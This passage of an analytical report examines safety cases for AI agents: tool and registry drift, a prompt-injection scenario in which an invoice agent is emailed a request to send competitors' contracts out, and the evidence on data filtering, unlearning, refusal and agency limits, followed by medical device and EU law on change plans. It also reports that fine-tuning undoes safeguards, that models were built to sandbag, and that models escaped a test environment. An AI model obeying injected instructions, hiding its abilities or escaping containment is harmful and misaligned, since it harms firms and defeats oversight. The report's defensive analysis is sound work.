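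Changes on the suppliers' side are easier to measure. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network addresses, and 40.6% had done so without changing their identifier. The remote address of 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host while the name stayed the same. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the agent's software can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

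The 51.1% applies only to servers with more than one version, since the others can't have changed between versions. That is about 21% of the whole registry. Many of the silent changes were rewritten descriptions, which may only have improved the English. But the registry doesn't record tool definitions, so a supplier could change what a tool does without the change appearing in these numbers.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found that about 12% of entries changed within 30 days. Among servers observed often enough to judge, three-quarters never changed, and the most active 5% produced 61% of the changes. The average daily rate of change is therefore misleading, since assuming that each change affected a different server would imply that 36% of entries change within 30 days, three times the true figure. Bharti's data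 cover only what the registry publishes about each server, not the live tools.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,273 versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, suppliers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%, and the average server offered more tools than before. These servers had about 18 versions each, so they were probably updated more often than most. The percentages compare first versions with latest ones, so they are not annual rates.

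If a firm picks five servers at random from the registry, the chance that at least one entry changes within a month is about 47% at Bharti's 30-day rate. A safety case that describes five outside tools therefore has a roughly even chance of being out of date in some detail by the next month, even if most of those details don't matter.

### Three additions to the invoice agent

The software developer Simon Willison has a simple test for dangerous combinations. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions:

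- the agent can read private data
- it reads content that an attacker could have written
- it can send information out.

An agent is vulnerable to data theft if it can access private data, read text that an attacker could have written, and send data out. This is because language models can't reliably tell their operator's instructions from instructions in the text they read. In an attack known as prompt injection, an attacker puts a command in an email or web page, and the agent may follow it by fetching the private data and sending it out. The theft fails if the agent lacks any one of these three abilities.

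Suppose the firm adds three tools to its invoice agent. In March it lets the agent read supplier emails to find missing invoices. The reviewer notes that outsiders write these emails, but the agent can't reply to them. In April the agent gets read-only access to a shared drive with supplier contracts, which looks safe because the agent can't alter or delete files. In May it gets a tool for sending payment confirmations, which the reviewer approves as a tool that writes short, polite emails.

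An email that appears to come from a supplier then asks the agent to attach three competitors' contracts to its next confirmation, for "reconciliation". If the agent complies, it reads only files it has permission to read and sends an email it has permission to send. The computing costs a few cents, every connection goes to an allowed host, and no money leaves the bank. The agent has stayed within every limit and still sent the firm's confidential prices to someone outside the firm.

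In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call it permission laundering when an agent passes the permission check on each tool but still produces an effect that nobody would have permitted.

A filter that looks for malicious instructions gives limited protection, because an attacker can keep sending emails until one gets through. Willison notes that sellers often claim such filters catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in security.

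The invoice agent already met weak versions of all three conditions before March. Suppliers write the invoices it reads, purchase orders are private, and each payment can include a line of text for the recipient. If the bank allowed 100 characters per payment, 40 payments a day could carry 4,000 characters, enough for a short price list, but only to suppliers on the firm's list. The later additions let anyone with the agent's email address give it commands, make whole contracts available to it and allow attachments. A yes-or-no test that already returned yes in January would not show this growth.

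### What a review of each tool misses

An agent with n tools has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of tools, so going from 4 tools to 12 raises the number of pairs from 6 to 66. Checking pairs would not be enough for Willison's test, because each of its three conditions may come from a different tool. The number of groups of three is n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6, which rises from 4 to 220 for the same agent.

Most combinations are harmless. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) estimated how many are not. They studied skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. They labelled each skill with its capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network, and checked it for ten forbidden combinations of capabilities. Of 1,520 skills, 651 passed individually. An automatic scanner found that 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills had a forbidden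 combination between them.

That is an upper limit, because the scanner looks for patterns in text and often misreads them. The researchers had two language models assess 200 of the flagged cases and a person check all 200. About 18% were real risks. With a further assumption about how the cases overlap, this means roughly 4% of all pairs are risky. At that rate, 6 pairs would contain 0.2 risky ones on average, and 66 pairs would contain nearly three. A firm's tools aren't a random sample of skills, so its own number could be much higher or lower.

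A dangerous pair of skills determines what an agent can reach, but whether the agent tries depends on the model. When Wang and colleagues asked models to download a file and run it, Claude Haiku 4.5 at least partly attempted it in all 39 trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control test that varied only the installed skills, models complied most often with none installed. A model's refusal therefore doesn't show that the combination of skills is safe.

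If a firm knows which combinations it wants to rule out, a reviewer doesn't have to check all 66 pairs by hand. The firm can label each tool, pool the labels and check the whole set once. If the whole set contains no forbidden combination, no smaller group within it does either. Spera's method extends this to capabilities that arise from others. It starts with everything the system has, adds whatever those capabilities make possible, and repeats until nothing new appears. A computer can do this quickly. But the result depends on the list of rules, and a firm that hadn't thought of the text line in a bank payment would not have a rule for it.

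The three reviews in March, April and May would have been enough if each reviewer had examined the agent with the new tool attached, instead of just the new tool. The May review would then have caught the problem, and the firm could have limited the tool to sending a fixed message to each supplier's address on file.

Jiang and colleagues propose a control that should need less revision as tools are added. Each piece of data carries a list of places it may go, and when the agent combines two pieces, the result may go only to places on both lists. A summary of a contract would keep the contract's restrictions, so a new mail tool couldn't send it anywhere the contract may not go. Their claim covers only data movements that the checking software can detect, and someone still has to label the contracts and tools correctly.

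### Freezing the deployment

A defender of external limits could make premise 4 true by requiring the firm to run exactly what it had approved. Any new tool, permission or model would need a new safety case. This might be reasonable for a drug pump or a reactor control.

Freezing an agent's tools and data connections at approval would remove much of the reason for using one in most business software. The firm will change banks, take on suppliers who send invoices in a new format and want the agent to do related jobs. Outside services will also change in ways the firm can't control. Liu and colleagues tested remote MCP servers every week and found that the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over three months. A frozen agent that relied on them would gradually stop working. The firm would also have to refuse security fixes or seek approval for each one. Staff who had to wait months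 for an official connector might paste the documents into another system.

A workable rule would let small changes through and require a fresh review when a change widened what the deployment could do. To apply it, the firm would have to measure at least the following:

- which actions, records and destinations the agent can reach that it couldn't reach at approval, including through allowed hosts and other agents
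- how many people can put text in front of the agent, which private records it can read, and how much it can send and to whom
- the most harm that one action could do
- whether any tool definition, locally installed code or model version differs from the approved one
- which permissions the agent no longer needs.

Growth under any of the first three headings should trigger a full review. A change in a definition or a model version should trigger automatic tests first, and a full review only if the tests show that the system can reach more than before. If every such change required a full review, the firm with five outside tools might need a new safety case nearly every other month. A leftover permission needs no review, because the firm can withdraw it.

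A firm has to compare its current configuration with the one that was approved, not with last week's. *MCP-38* warns that a supplier can make a series of small changes, none of which raises an alarm on its own. A firm that reset its baseline after each change would never see how much had changed in total.

The firm can detect changes in definitions by storing a hash of each one, a short code that changes if the text does. Bharti recommends rechecking a registry description whenever its hash changes and periodically checking the whole catalogue. Watching only the entries that changed before works badly. When rechecks were limited to 5% of entries, this approach found only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions later changed, because few of them had changed before.

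Hashing a tool's definition doesn't detect changes to the code behind it on a supplier's machine. The firm can keep a fixed copy of a tool it runs itself, but for a remote tool it must assume that the supplier may do anything the tool's credential permits. If the accounting supplier's mail function would take the agent outside B, the agent's key should exclude that function from the start.

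## Bounds built into the model

Premise 5 of the argument for external limits is that the model cannot defeat them. The invoice agent's firewall and the bank's payment service are software, and software has flaws. A firm that claims its agent can reach only three hosts is therefore also claiming that the model can't find a way to reach a fourth. So even a safety case built entirely on external limits contains a claim about what the model cannot do.

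This is why Convergence Analysis, in its Bounded AI proposal, wants designers to match such controls to limits on the model's own capability. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its most advanced models had escaped a controlled test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Premise 5 is therefore false for some models in some enclosures, and a company that relies on it has to show that it is true for its own model and enclosure.

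### How much inability an enclosure needs

Premise 5 is weaker than the model claim. The firm only has to show that the model, with the tools and computing resources it has in this deployment, can't get past this firewall, this gateway and these payment limits, or persuade an administrator to relax them. It doesn't have to show that the model could never write malware for anyone. A chess program running on the same servers would satisfy premise 5 without any testing.

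A stronger enclosure also reduces what the firm has to prove. If the firewall runs on a machine where the agent has no account, the firm no longer needs evidence that the agent can't misuse an account there. If the agent can't send messages to staff, its persuasiveness matters less.

However, nobody can list every way of defeating an enclosure, because the list would have to include flaws that nobody has found yet. The firm also has to establish premise 5 again for each more capable model, even if every setting stays the same. The firm could instead argue that its model would never try to escape, but that is a claim about the model's disposition, which needs different evidence.

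Since an external case needs some inability anyway, a developer might prefer to create it deliberately. Researchers have proposed several ways to do so.

### Training on a narrow domain

The surest way to keep a model from doing something is never to train it on anything similar. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape a protein folds into from the sequence of its building blocks. It can't write an email or probe a firewall, because it only outputs predicted structures. The Bounded AI proposal gives AlphaFold as an example of an existing system that brings large benefits and won't cause an existential catastrophe on its own.

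"On its own" matters because if someone gives AlphaFold to a general-purpose agent as a tool, the combined system can do whatever the agent can do with good protein predictions. A narrow model can also be dangerous within its domain, as a model trained only to design poisons would be.

A narrow model could do much of the invoice agent's work, such as reading the supplier's name, the amount and the date and matching them with a purchase order, without learning to write a persuasive message. It would probably fail when a supplier wrote that half the order had arrived damaged and proposed splitting the bill. Firms pay for general models because those models can handle such cases. Narrow training therefore gives the best evidence that a model can't do something, but it also removes much of what makes general models useful.

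General models also have unplanned gaps in their abilities. Writing in early 2025, Mateusz was somewhat encouraged that OpenAI's o1 could answer PhD-level questions but couldn't play tic-tac-toe perfectly. An accidental gap is a poor bound because the next version may not have it. Mateusz acknowledges that such gaps may close, in which case developers would have to shape a model's abilities on purpose.

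### Filtering the training data

A developer of a general model can try leaving one subject out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology related to biological weapons. They measured the model's knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless in themselves but cover topics close to bioweapons work.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and 550 billion tokens of training text. They left the text unfiltered for one model. For the others, a program searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. It flagged about 8% of the main training set. The stricter filter removed every flagged document. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last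 stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The filtered models scored no better than chance on a version of the test that didn't show them the answer choices side by side. The researchers found no overall loss of ability in other subjects. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of related scientific papers, over 10,000 training steps. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by the best earlier methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't raise their scores, which suggests that a firm could fine-tune such a model on its own invoices without restoring the missing knowledge.

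This is a good result, but 10,000 steps is a modest attack. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $85 at the $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier for an H100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training material would be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. The study shows that relearning the subject is expensive, at least for models of this size, but not whether a determined group could pay for it.

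Filtering was a much weaker barrier when the researchers supplied the missing information. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models lacked the facts but answered well when given the abstract, because they could still read it. A web search tool could supply the same facts in an ordinary deployment.

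O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the search tool could look the information up directly, so the model would add little. This is convincing for a single fact in a readable abstract, but less so for an agent that can search hundreds of papers and act on what it finds.

Circuit breaking, which is applied after training to scramble the model's internal processing of a chosen subject, stopped models from using abstracts supplied with the questions. Combining it with filtering gave better protection than either method alone. But no model in the study withstood being fine-tuned and then questioned with the abstract supplied.

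A filter on training data therefore bounds what a model knows, but what the model can do also depends on what someone lets it read. If the safety case includes a claim that the model can't answer questions about a subject, that claim holds only with an external limit on search tools and documents. Because external limits also depend on what the model is unable to do, the two kinds of bound depend on each other here.

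In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a filter that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. Models can learn from short fragments of text. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. A filter that removes whole documents must either leave such fragments in or discard a lot of harmless text with them.

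Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge instead, while preserving knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they filtered whole documents instead, the result matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing, a much weaker effect. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging, though the largest commercial models are far bigger than any in the study.

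It is less clear that filtering could make premise 5 true. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and report that it seems not to work for tendencies such as producing toxic text. Escaping an enclosure takes skills that an office agent also needs, such as programming, reading manuals and writing plausible messages. Neither study tested whether filtering can remove these skills. A developer that removed all the relevant text might end up with something close to a narrow model.

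### Unlearning

In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model further so that it becomes less likely to answer questions correctly about one subject, while trying to leave its other answers unchanged. This takes far less computation than retraining from scratch, and the immediate results look good. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) reports cutting a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WMDP-Bio from 64% to 30%, where guessing would give 25%. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by only about one percentage point.

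The researchers then fine-tuned the model for 200 steps, which restored nearly all the lost performance. They got similar results with two older methods, where even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored it. Their own method held up better against fine-tuning on Wikipedia but failed against fine-tuning on biology papers, including those with no hazardous content. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight unlearning methods and found that as few as 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo the best of them.

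Such a quick recovery suggests that the knowledge was never removed. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that existing methods tend to hide knowledge instead of erasing it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares unlearned models with one retrained without the unwanted data. Fine-tuning the retrained model on harmless text should not bring back the unwanted content, because that model never learned it, whereas unlearned models tend to recover it.

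A regulator can test whether a model still has virology knowledge by training it on Wikipedia articles about unrelated subjects. Those articles can't teach virology, so if the model's virology score recovers, it still had the knowledge. The unlearned models in these studies often fail this test, while the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues pass it.

Unlearning is more useful to a developer that keeps the weights. McKinney and colleagues saved the change their method had made to the weights and reapplied it after fine-tuning. This lowered the hazardous score again, even when the model had been fine-tuned on the hazardous papers themselves. A developer that lets customers fine-tune models on its own servers could reapply the change each time. But this protection would depend on the developer keeping control of the weights, since someone who stole a copy could fine-tune it without reapplying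 the change.

### Trained refusal

Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. Refusal is a disposition, and a model that refuses a request may still have the ability to fulfil it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, reports the view that safety training often adds a behavioural "wrapper" around abilities that remain in place. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

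A refusal also depends on the model recognising that something is wrong. The email requesting three competitors' contracts from the invoice agent looked like routine bookkeeping. Under premise 5, the agent might also bypass a limit without being asked to, as a step towards a task its owner did assign. In that case, the disposition that matters is a reluctance to bypass barriers that are in the way.

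Developers may be able to strengthen that disposition, since the newer models in Anthropic's reruns behaved better than Mythos 5. Better behavior reduces risk, and ControlAI's wording would let a developer rely on it. But it doesn't show that the system *can't* do a particular thing.

Refusal training and data filtering can work together. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and to keep answering ordinary ones. They had already removed medical tokens from one model's training data, and that model refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. Filtering may make a model easier to control in the filtered subject, though this experiment used only small models.

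### Limits on measured agency

The most recent kind of proposal would limit how independently a model pursues goals, regardless of what it knows. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, divide agency into three parts that they hope to measure separately from intelligence:

- preference rigidity, or how consistently the system keeps the same preferences from one task to another
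- independent operation, or how far it proceeds without asking a person
- goal persistence, or how long it keeps pursuing a goal and trying new strategies when it meets obstacles.

Trained probes, which are simple statistical tools that read a property from a model's internal activity, would measure these properties. Software would control them by shifting that activity in the direction that lowers or raises the reading. Regulators could then set limits for each industry and a ceiling above which nobody could develop or deploy a system. Insurers could charge more for systems with high readings.

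Goal persistence bears directly on premise 5. A firewall is an obstacle to an agent trying to finish a task, and an agent that stops at the first refused connection is much easier to contain than one that keeps looking for another route. Boddy and Joseph suggest that agents in critical infrastructure should have low rigidity and independence but high persistence, for reliability. High persistence seems to be the wrong setting if the firm relies on an enclosure.

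Boddy and Joseph say that the approach still needs empirical validation. They haven't shown that anyone can reduce a model's persistence without making it worse at its job, or that the readings stay accurate when a model is under pressure to finish a task. A limit on agency would also do little to reduce the severity of harm, since an agent with no persistence can delete a database with one command.

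The sliders don't quite fit the definition of an intrinsic bound either. They act inside the model, but separate software applies them each time the model runs, so someone who stole the weights could run the model without that software. A developer might avoid this by training a low level of agency into the weights, but would then have to show that fine-tuning couldn't raise it again.

### Why inability is hard to show

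One success shows that a model can do something. Failures are weaker evidence that it can't, because the tester may have asked in the wrong way. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens, so nobody can try them all. If a model fails on all 1,000 prompts in a test, a statistician can be 95% confident that it would succeed on fewer than about 0.3% of prompts chosen in the same way, but this estimate doesn't apply to the prompts of an attacker, who would choose them differently.

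Better ways of eliciting a model's abilities can change the test result completely. Che and colleagues tested unlearned versions of a model that had originally scored 70% on WMDP-Bio. The table gives the scores for three of the eight unlearning methods without any attack, after the best prompt-only attack, and after the best attack that altered the model's weights or internal activity.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best attack through prompts | Best attack on the model itself |
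|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester using only prompts would have concluded that the first method removed nearly all the knowledge. The third method looks by far the strongest, but the model it produced often struggled to write fluently, so it had lost a lot besides its knowledge of biology.

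Fine-tuning is therefore one of the better tests of inability. In these experiments it usually recovered more capability than the best prompt-based attacks, so a model that still fails after fine-tuning will probably also fail when given a new kind of prompt. However, O'Brien and colleagues point out that their own attacks set only a lower limit on what the worst attack could achieve, so even this test gives no guarantee.

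Fine-tuning can also teach a model something it didn't know, which would make a real inability look like a hidden ability. The amount of training helps to distinguish the two, because a model that reaches full performance after a single example almost certainly had the ability already, while one that needs 300 million tokens is probably learning it. Anyone who claims that a model lacks an ability should therefore report how much fine-tuning it received before it failed the test.

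A third problem arises if the model performs below its ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team questioned the models, examined their internal activity and trained them further, but could not reliably tell which ones were underperforming. Training on one correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes raised the other models' scores too. This ambiguity matters less for a safety case than for identifying underperforming models, because the developer can use the higher score.

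The red team had built those models to underperform, so the exercise doesn't show how often ordinary models do so. But AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the international review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, warns that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and behave differently in each.

To make the task more manageable for premise 5, the firm could build a sealed copy of its own enclosure, plant flaws of increasing difficulty in it and see which ones the model finds after training on similar examples. If the model misses even the easy flaws, the firm has a margin of safety. If it finds all but the hardest, the firm's case depends on the real firewall and payment service having no flaws that are easier to find than the ones it missed. Few firms could show that, especially for a bank's software, which they can't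 inspect.

### Copies, wrong settings and new tools

The earlier tests of external limits can also be applied to these bounds. The next table covers the bounds for which there is some evidence, with external limits in the last row for comparison.

| Bound | Someone copies the weights | Someone misconfigures the firewall | Someone fine-tunes the model | Someone adds tools or documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
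| Data filtering | Holds | Holds unless the model can now look up what it lacks | Held for 10,000 steps in one study | Fails if they supply the missing facts |
| Unlearning | Holds until the new owner fine-tunes the copy | Holds, with the same exception for most methods | Fails within 16 to 200 steps | Some methods hold |
| Trained refusal | Holds until the new owner fine-tunes the copy | Unaffected | Can fail after ten examples | Misses steps that look harmless |
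| External limits | Do not apply to the copy | Can fail | Hold if the model gets no better at evading them | May not cover the new route |

Intrinsic bounds work best against misconfiguration and theft, which external limits handle worst. A mistyped firewall rule does not undo the filtering of training data, and a stolen copy of the weights still lacks the knowledge that was filtered out. An intrinsic bound is therefore a good second limit, because a mistake that opens the firewall usually doesn't change the model's abilities.

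A limit built into the model also fails in a different pattern from limits set separately at each firm. Suppose again that 1,000 firms each have a 0.5% chance of a faulty firewall, that they all run the same model, and that there is a 10% chance the developer is wrong about what the model cannot do. If the second limit were instead a separate setting at each firm, with a 10% chance of failing wherever the firewall had failed, the chance of at least one double failure would be 39%. With the shared model it is about 10%, because the developer is either right for all the firms or wrong for all of them. If the developer is wrong, though, about five firms are exposed at once, and none of them could have corrected the mistake by being more careful.

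Intrinsic bounds can also reduce the severity of harm where a spending cap can't. For example, a model that never learned how to make a nerve agent and has no way to look it up can't explain the process to a chemist, however much it is allowed to spend.

But much of the harm an office agent could do requires no rare knowledge. The invoice agent can overpay a supplier because its job is to pay suppliers, and no training method will remove its ability to make wrong payments without also removing its ability to make correct ones. So the firm still needs the bank's limit of 40 payments a day, and evidence that the model can't get around it.

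## Intended use, off-label use and change plans in medical device law

A safety case describes one use of an AI system in one setting, but the seller or the user may later want something different from it. US medical device law has dealt with this problem for decades. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a device for a declared use, but doctors sometimes use it for something else and makers sometimes want to change it.

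FDA guidance describes hypothetical AI software that analyses images of skin lesions, including their colour and changes in size, to help a primary care provider make a diagnosis. The maker has tested it with one particular camera.

### How the seller's intent fixes the use

The US legal definition of a medical device includes products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The intended use therefore determines whether FDA has authority over a piece of software and what its maker must prove about it.

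Section 801.4 of the federal regulations, *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021), defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the device's labelling. FDA can infer that intent from labels, advertisements, remarks by sales staff, the device's design and how the maker distributes it. A maker therefore can't avoid the rule by printing a narrow label and telling customers about broader uses.

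Suppose the maker's support staff learn that dentists are using the skin software on lesions inside the mouth. If FDA has already authorised the device, the maker's knowledge that health care providers use it this way does not by itself create a new intended use. An advertisement aimed at dentists would be much stronger evidence of one.

The intended use can also change after the maker has sold the device. If a distributor buys the skin software and sells it to dentists for mouth lesions, the distributor must supply adequate labelling for that use. Under the eCFR's *Medical devices; adequate directions for use*, this normally means directions that let a layman use the device safely for its intended purpose. For a prescription device, the labelling must instead give a licensed practitioner information such as hazards and side effects.

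An authorisation covers a device for its intended use, so an authorisation for skin lesions is no evidence that the software works on mouths. A maker seeking *approval*, the route for the riskiest devices, must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. A maker seeking *clearance* must show that the device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, which is a device already legally on sale. FDA first checks that the two have the same intended use and then compares their technology. A third route, De Novo, is for low- and moderate-risk devices that have no predicate.

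### What a doctor may do with the device

A practitioner may still use the device on mouths. Under section 396 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, *Practice of medicine* (2024), FDA's governing statute does not limit a health care practitioner's authority to use any legally marketed device "for any condition or disease". The only requirement is a legitimate relationship between practitioner and patient. Use outside the authorised purpose is called off-label use.

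Congress enacted this provision in 1997. It reflects a system in which FDA regulates products and the states regulate doctors. Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* quotes the Federation of State Medical Boards, which traces the states' role to the Tenth Amendment. A doctor who uses a device recklessly therefore answers to a state board, which can revoke the doctor's licence.

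Section 396 leaves in place FDA's power to impose conditions on a device's sale, distribution and labelling, and the ban on makers promoting unapproved uses. If the maker advertised the skin software for mouth lesions, the advertisement would be evidence of a new intended use that FDA had not authorised. Under the U.S. Code's *Misbranded drugs and devices*, a device is misbranded if its labelling is false or misleading in any particular.

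The label therefore restricts the seller but leaves the user largely free. In the earlier notation, FDA's decision limits which deployments D the maker may advertise, but it does not shrink E(M, D), the set of effects the device can produce in a deployment that a doctor chooses. Similarly, labeling an AI agent "for paying supplier invoices" would not limit what it can reach.

There seems to be no good national figure for how much device use is off-label. Section 396 doesn't require doctors to report off-label use, so anyone who wanted to measure it would have to study one kind of device at a time. An AI law could avoid this gap by requiring deployers to record what they use a system for.

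In 2021, a federal appeals court struck down FDA's ban on electric shock devices used on people who injure themselves or behave aggressively. Similar devices remained legal for other purposes, and the court held that section 396 left FDA without the power to ban a device for one use only. Congress gave FDA that power in 2022. FDA can now ban a particular intended use if the device involves substantial deception or an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury. If better labelling could solve the problem, FDA must first give the maker a chance to change the labelling. Once the ban is in force, the device is no longer "legally marketed" for that use, so section 396 no longer protects a doctor who wants to use it that way.

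The 2022 amendment shows that a legislature can prohibit a dangerous use without withdrawing the whole product. But FDA has to identify the use and go through rulemaking first, so this approach works better for practices that have already caused concern than for uses nobody has thought of yet.

### When a change needs a new submission

The maker of a cleared device needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, such as a change in design, materials or energy source. A major change in intended use also requires one. Approved devices have a lower threshold, and their makers generally must file a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. Makers record smaller changes in their own files, and makers of approved devices also report them to FDA periodically.

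An AI device can improve each time its maker retrains it on new data, and a separate review of every significant retraining would slow these improvements. In December 2022 Congress therefore added section 515C, which allows FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. If a later change is consistent with the plan, the maker doesn't need another submission.

The device must be safe and effective "without any change", so a maker can't get authorisation for a deficient device by promising to improve it later. FDA may require the change plan to include labelling for the changed device, performance requirements for the changes, and a duty to give notice if the device stops working as intended.

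Section 515C also controls which version of a device can serve as a predicate. A competitor that wants to show its product is equivalent to the skin software must compare it with the version FDA reviewed, without the changes the maker later made under its plan. A changed version can become a predicate only after FDA clears it in a new submission. Without this rule, a series of changes that FDA had never examined individually could become the standard for other companies' devices.

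### What goes into a change control plan

FDA published its guidance on change plans for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024. The current version dates from August 2025. According to The FDA Group, a consultancy, the update removed references to Biden-era AI policy. Both versions recommend the same three parts for a plan, and neither is legally binding.

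The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the reason for it. FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The description should state how often the changes will happen, whether software or a person will make them, and whether every copy of the device will change the same way. For automatic updates, FDA suggests setting boundaries on how far the software may change itself.

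The *modification protocol* describes how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests and the procedure for updating devices in use. It also sets the acceptance criteria in advance. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. FDA also asks whether the maker could return devices to an earlier version if an update went wrong.

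The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the tests in the protocol will control the risks. A reviewer can then trace each change to the risk it creates and to the test meant to catch that risk.

All changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. FDA thinks most changes to the conditions or patients for which the device is indicated would be too hard to assess in advance, though it allows for exceptions, such as specifying that the device can work with an additional component.

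FDA must authorize the device and its change plan together. The maker will usually need a new submission to change the plan. If it makes a significant change to the device without following the plan, the device generally becomes adulterated and misbranded, and FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. A maker that decides not to make a planned change hasn't violated the plan.

### FDA's worked examples

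The plan for the skin software allows the maker to extend the software to other phones and tablets if each device's camera meets minimum specifications and the software performs well enough in a specified test. In FDA's example, the maker tests two more smartphones, finds that performance is statistically equivalent, updates the labelling and tells users. The maker doesn't need to file a new submission. The table compares this with other changes that FDA describes for hypothetical devices with authorised plans.

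| Device | What the maker does | New submission? |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software | Adds two smartphones that meet the planned camera specification | No |
| Skin-lesion software | Adds a thermographic camera, which the plan doesn't mention | Yes |
| Skin-lesion software | Sells a version for patients to use themselves | Yes |
| Ventilator-setting software | Makes a planned change but tests it against a different reference standard | Yes |
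| Feeding-tube X-ray software | Adds a function that detects a collapsed lung | Yes |
| Intensive-care monitor | Claims that a retrained model can predict instability before it starts | Yes |

The version for patients would analyze the lesion in much the same way, but it is a problem because patients would receive the result without a professional to interpret it. An AI law that covered only the model and its tools would not address this kind of change in who uses the system.

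The feeding-tube maker trained the new function on the same image database as the original, and the new function was just as accurate. It still needs a new submission because the plan covered only better detection of misplaced tubes and compatibility with more X-ray machines. Similarly, a firm shouldn't be able to add a new tool to an AI agent under a plan that covers only improvements to existing tools.

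In the monitor example, the maker retrained the model to improve an existing function and found that the model had gained a new one. FDA requires a submission because the maker wants to add the new function to the device's indications for use, and the plan contained no method for testing predictions. Under a bounded-operation requirement, the new ability would matter even if the maker never advertised it. A change plan for an AI system would therefore have to include tests for unintended abilities.

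The monitor's plan also guards against gradual decline. To reduce false alarms, the maker may let sensitivity fall, but by no more than a fixed margin compared with the *original* device. Suppose the original detected 90% of cases and the margin was two percentage points. An update that took sensitivity below 88% should then fail. If the maker instead compared each update only with the one before, ten updates could reduce sensitivity to 70% without failing a test.

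### The EU AI Act on purpose and modification

The European Union's AI Act also starts from the seller's declared purpose. Article 3 defines *intended purpose* as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as specified in instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The Act's "provider" is roughly what this reference calls a developer.

The Act imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers of these systems must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under Article 26, deployers must take measures to ensure that they follow the instructions for use, so the Act restricts deployers more than section 396 restricts doctors.

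A *substantial modification* is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements) after such a modification, even if the same deployer keeps using the system. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment do not count as substantial. This is similar to an American change control plan, though the Act gives much less detail about the tests each change must pass.

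Under Article 25, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The third case has no close equivalent in section 396. Suppose the firm with the invoice agent used it to screen applicants for a job in accounts. The firm would become the provider of a high-risk system, even though it had only given existing software a new task. The original provider would normally have to cooperate and supply the necessary information, but not if it had clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. In that case, the firm could have all of a provider's duties without access to the evidence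 it needed to meet them.

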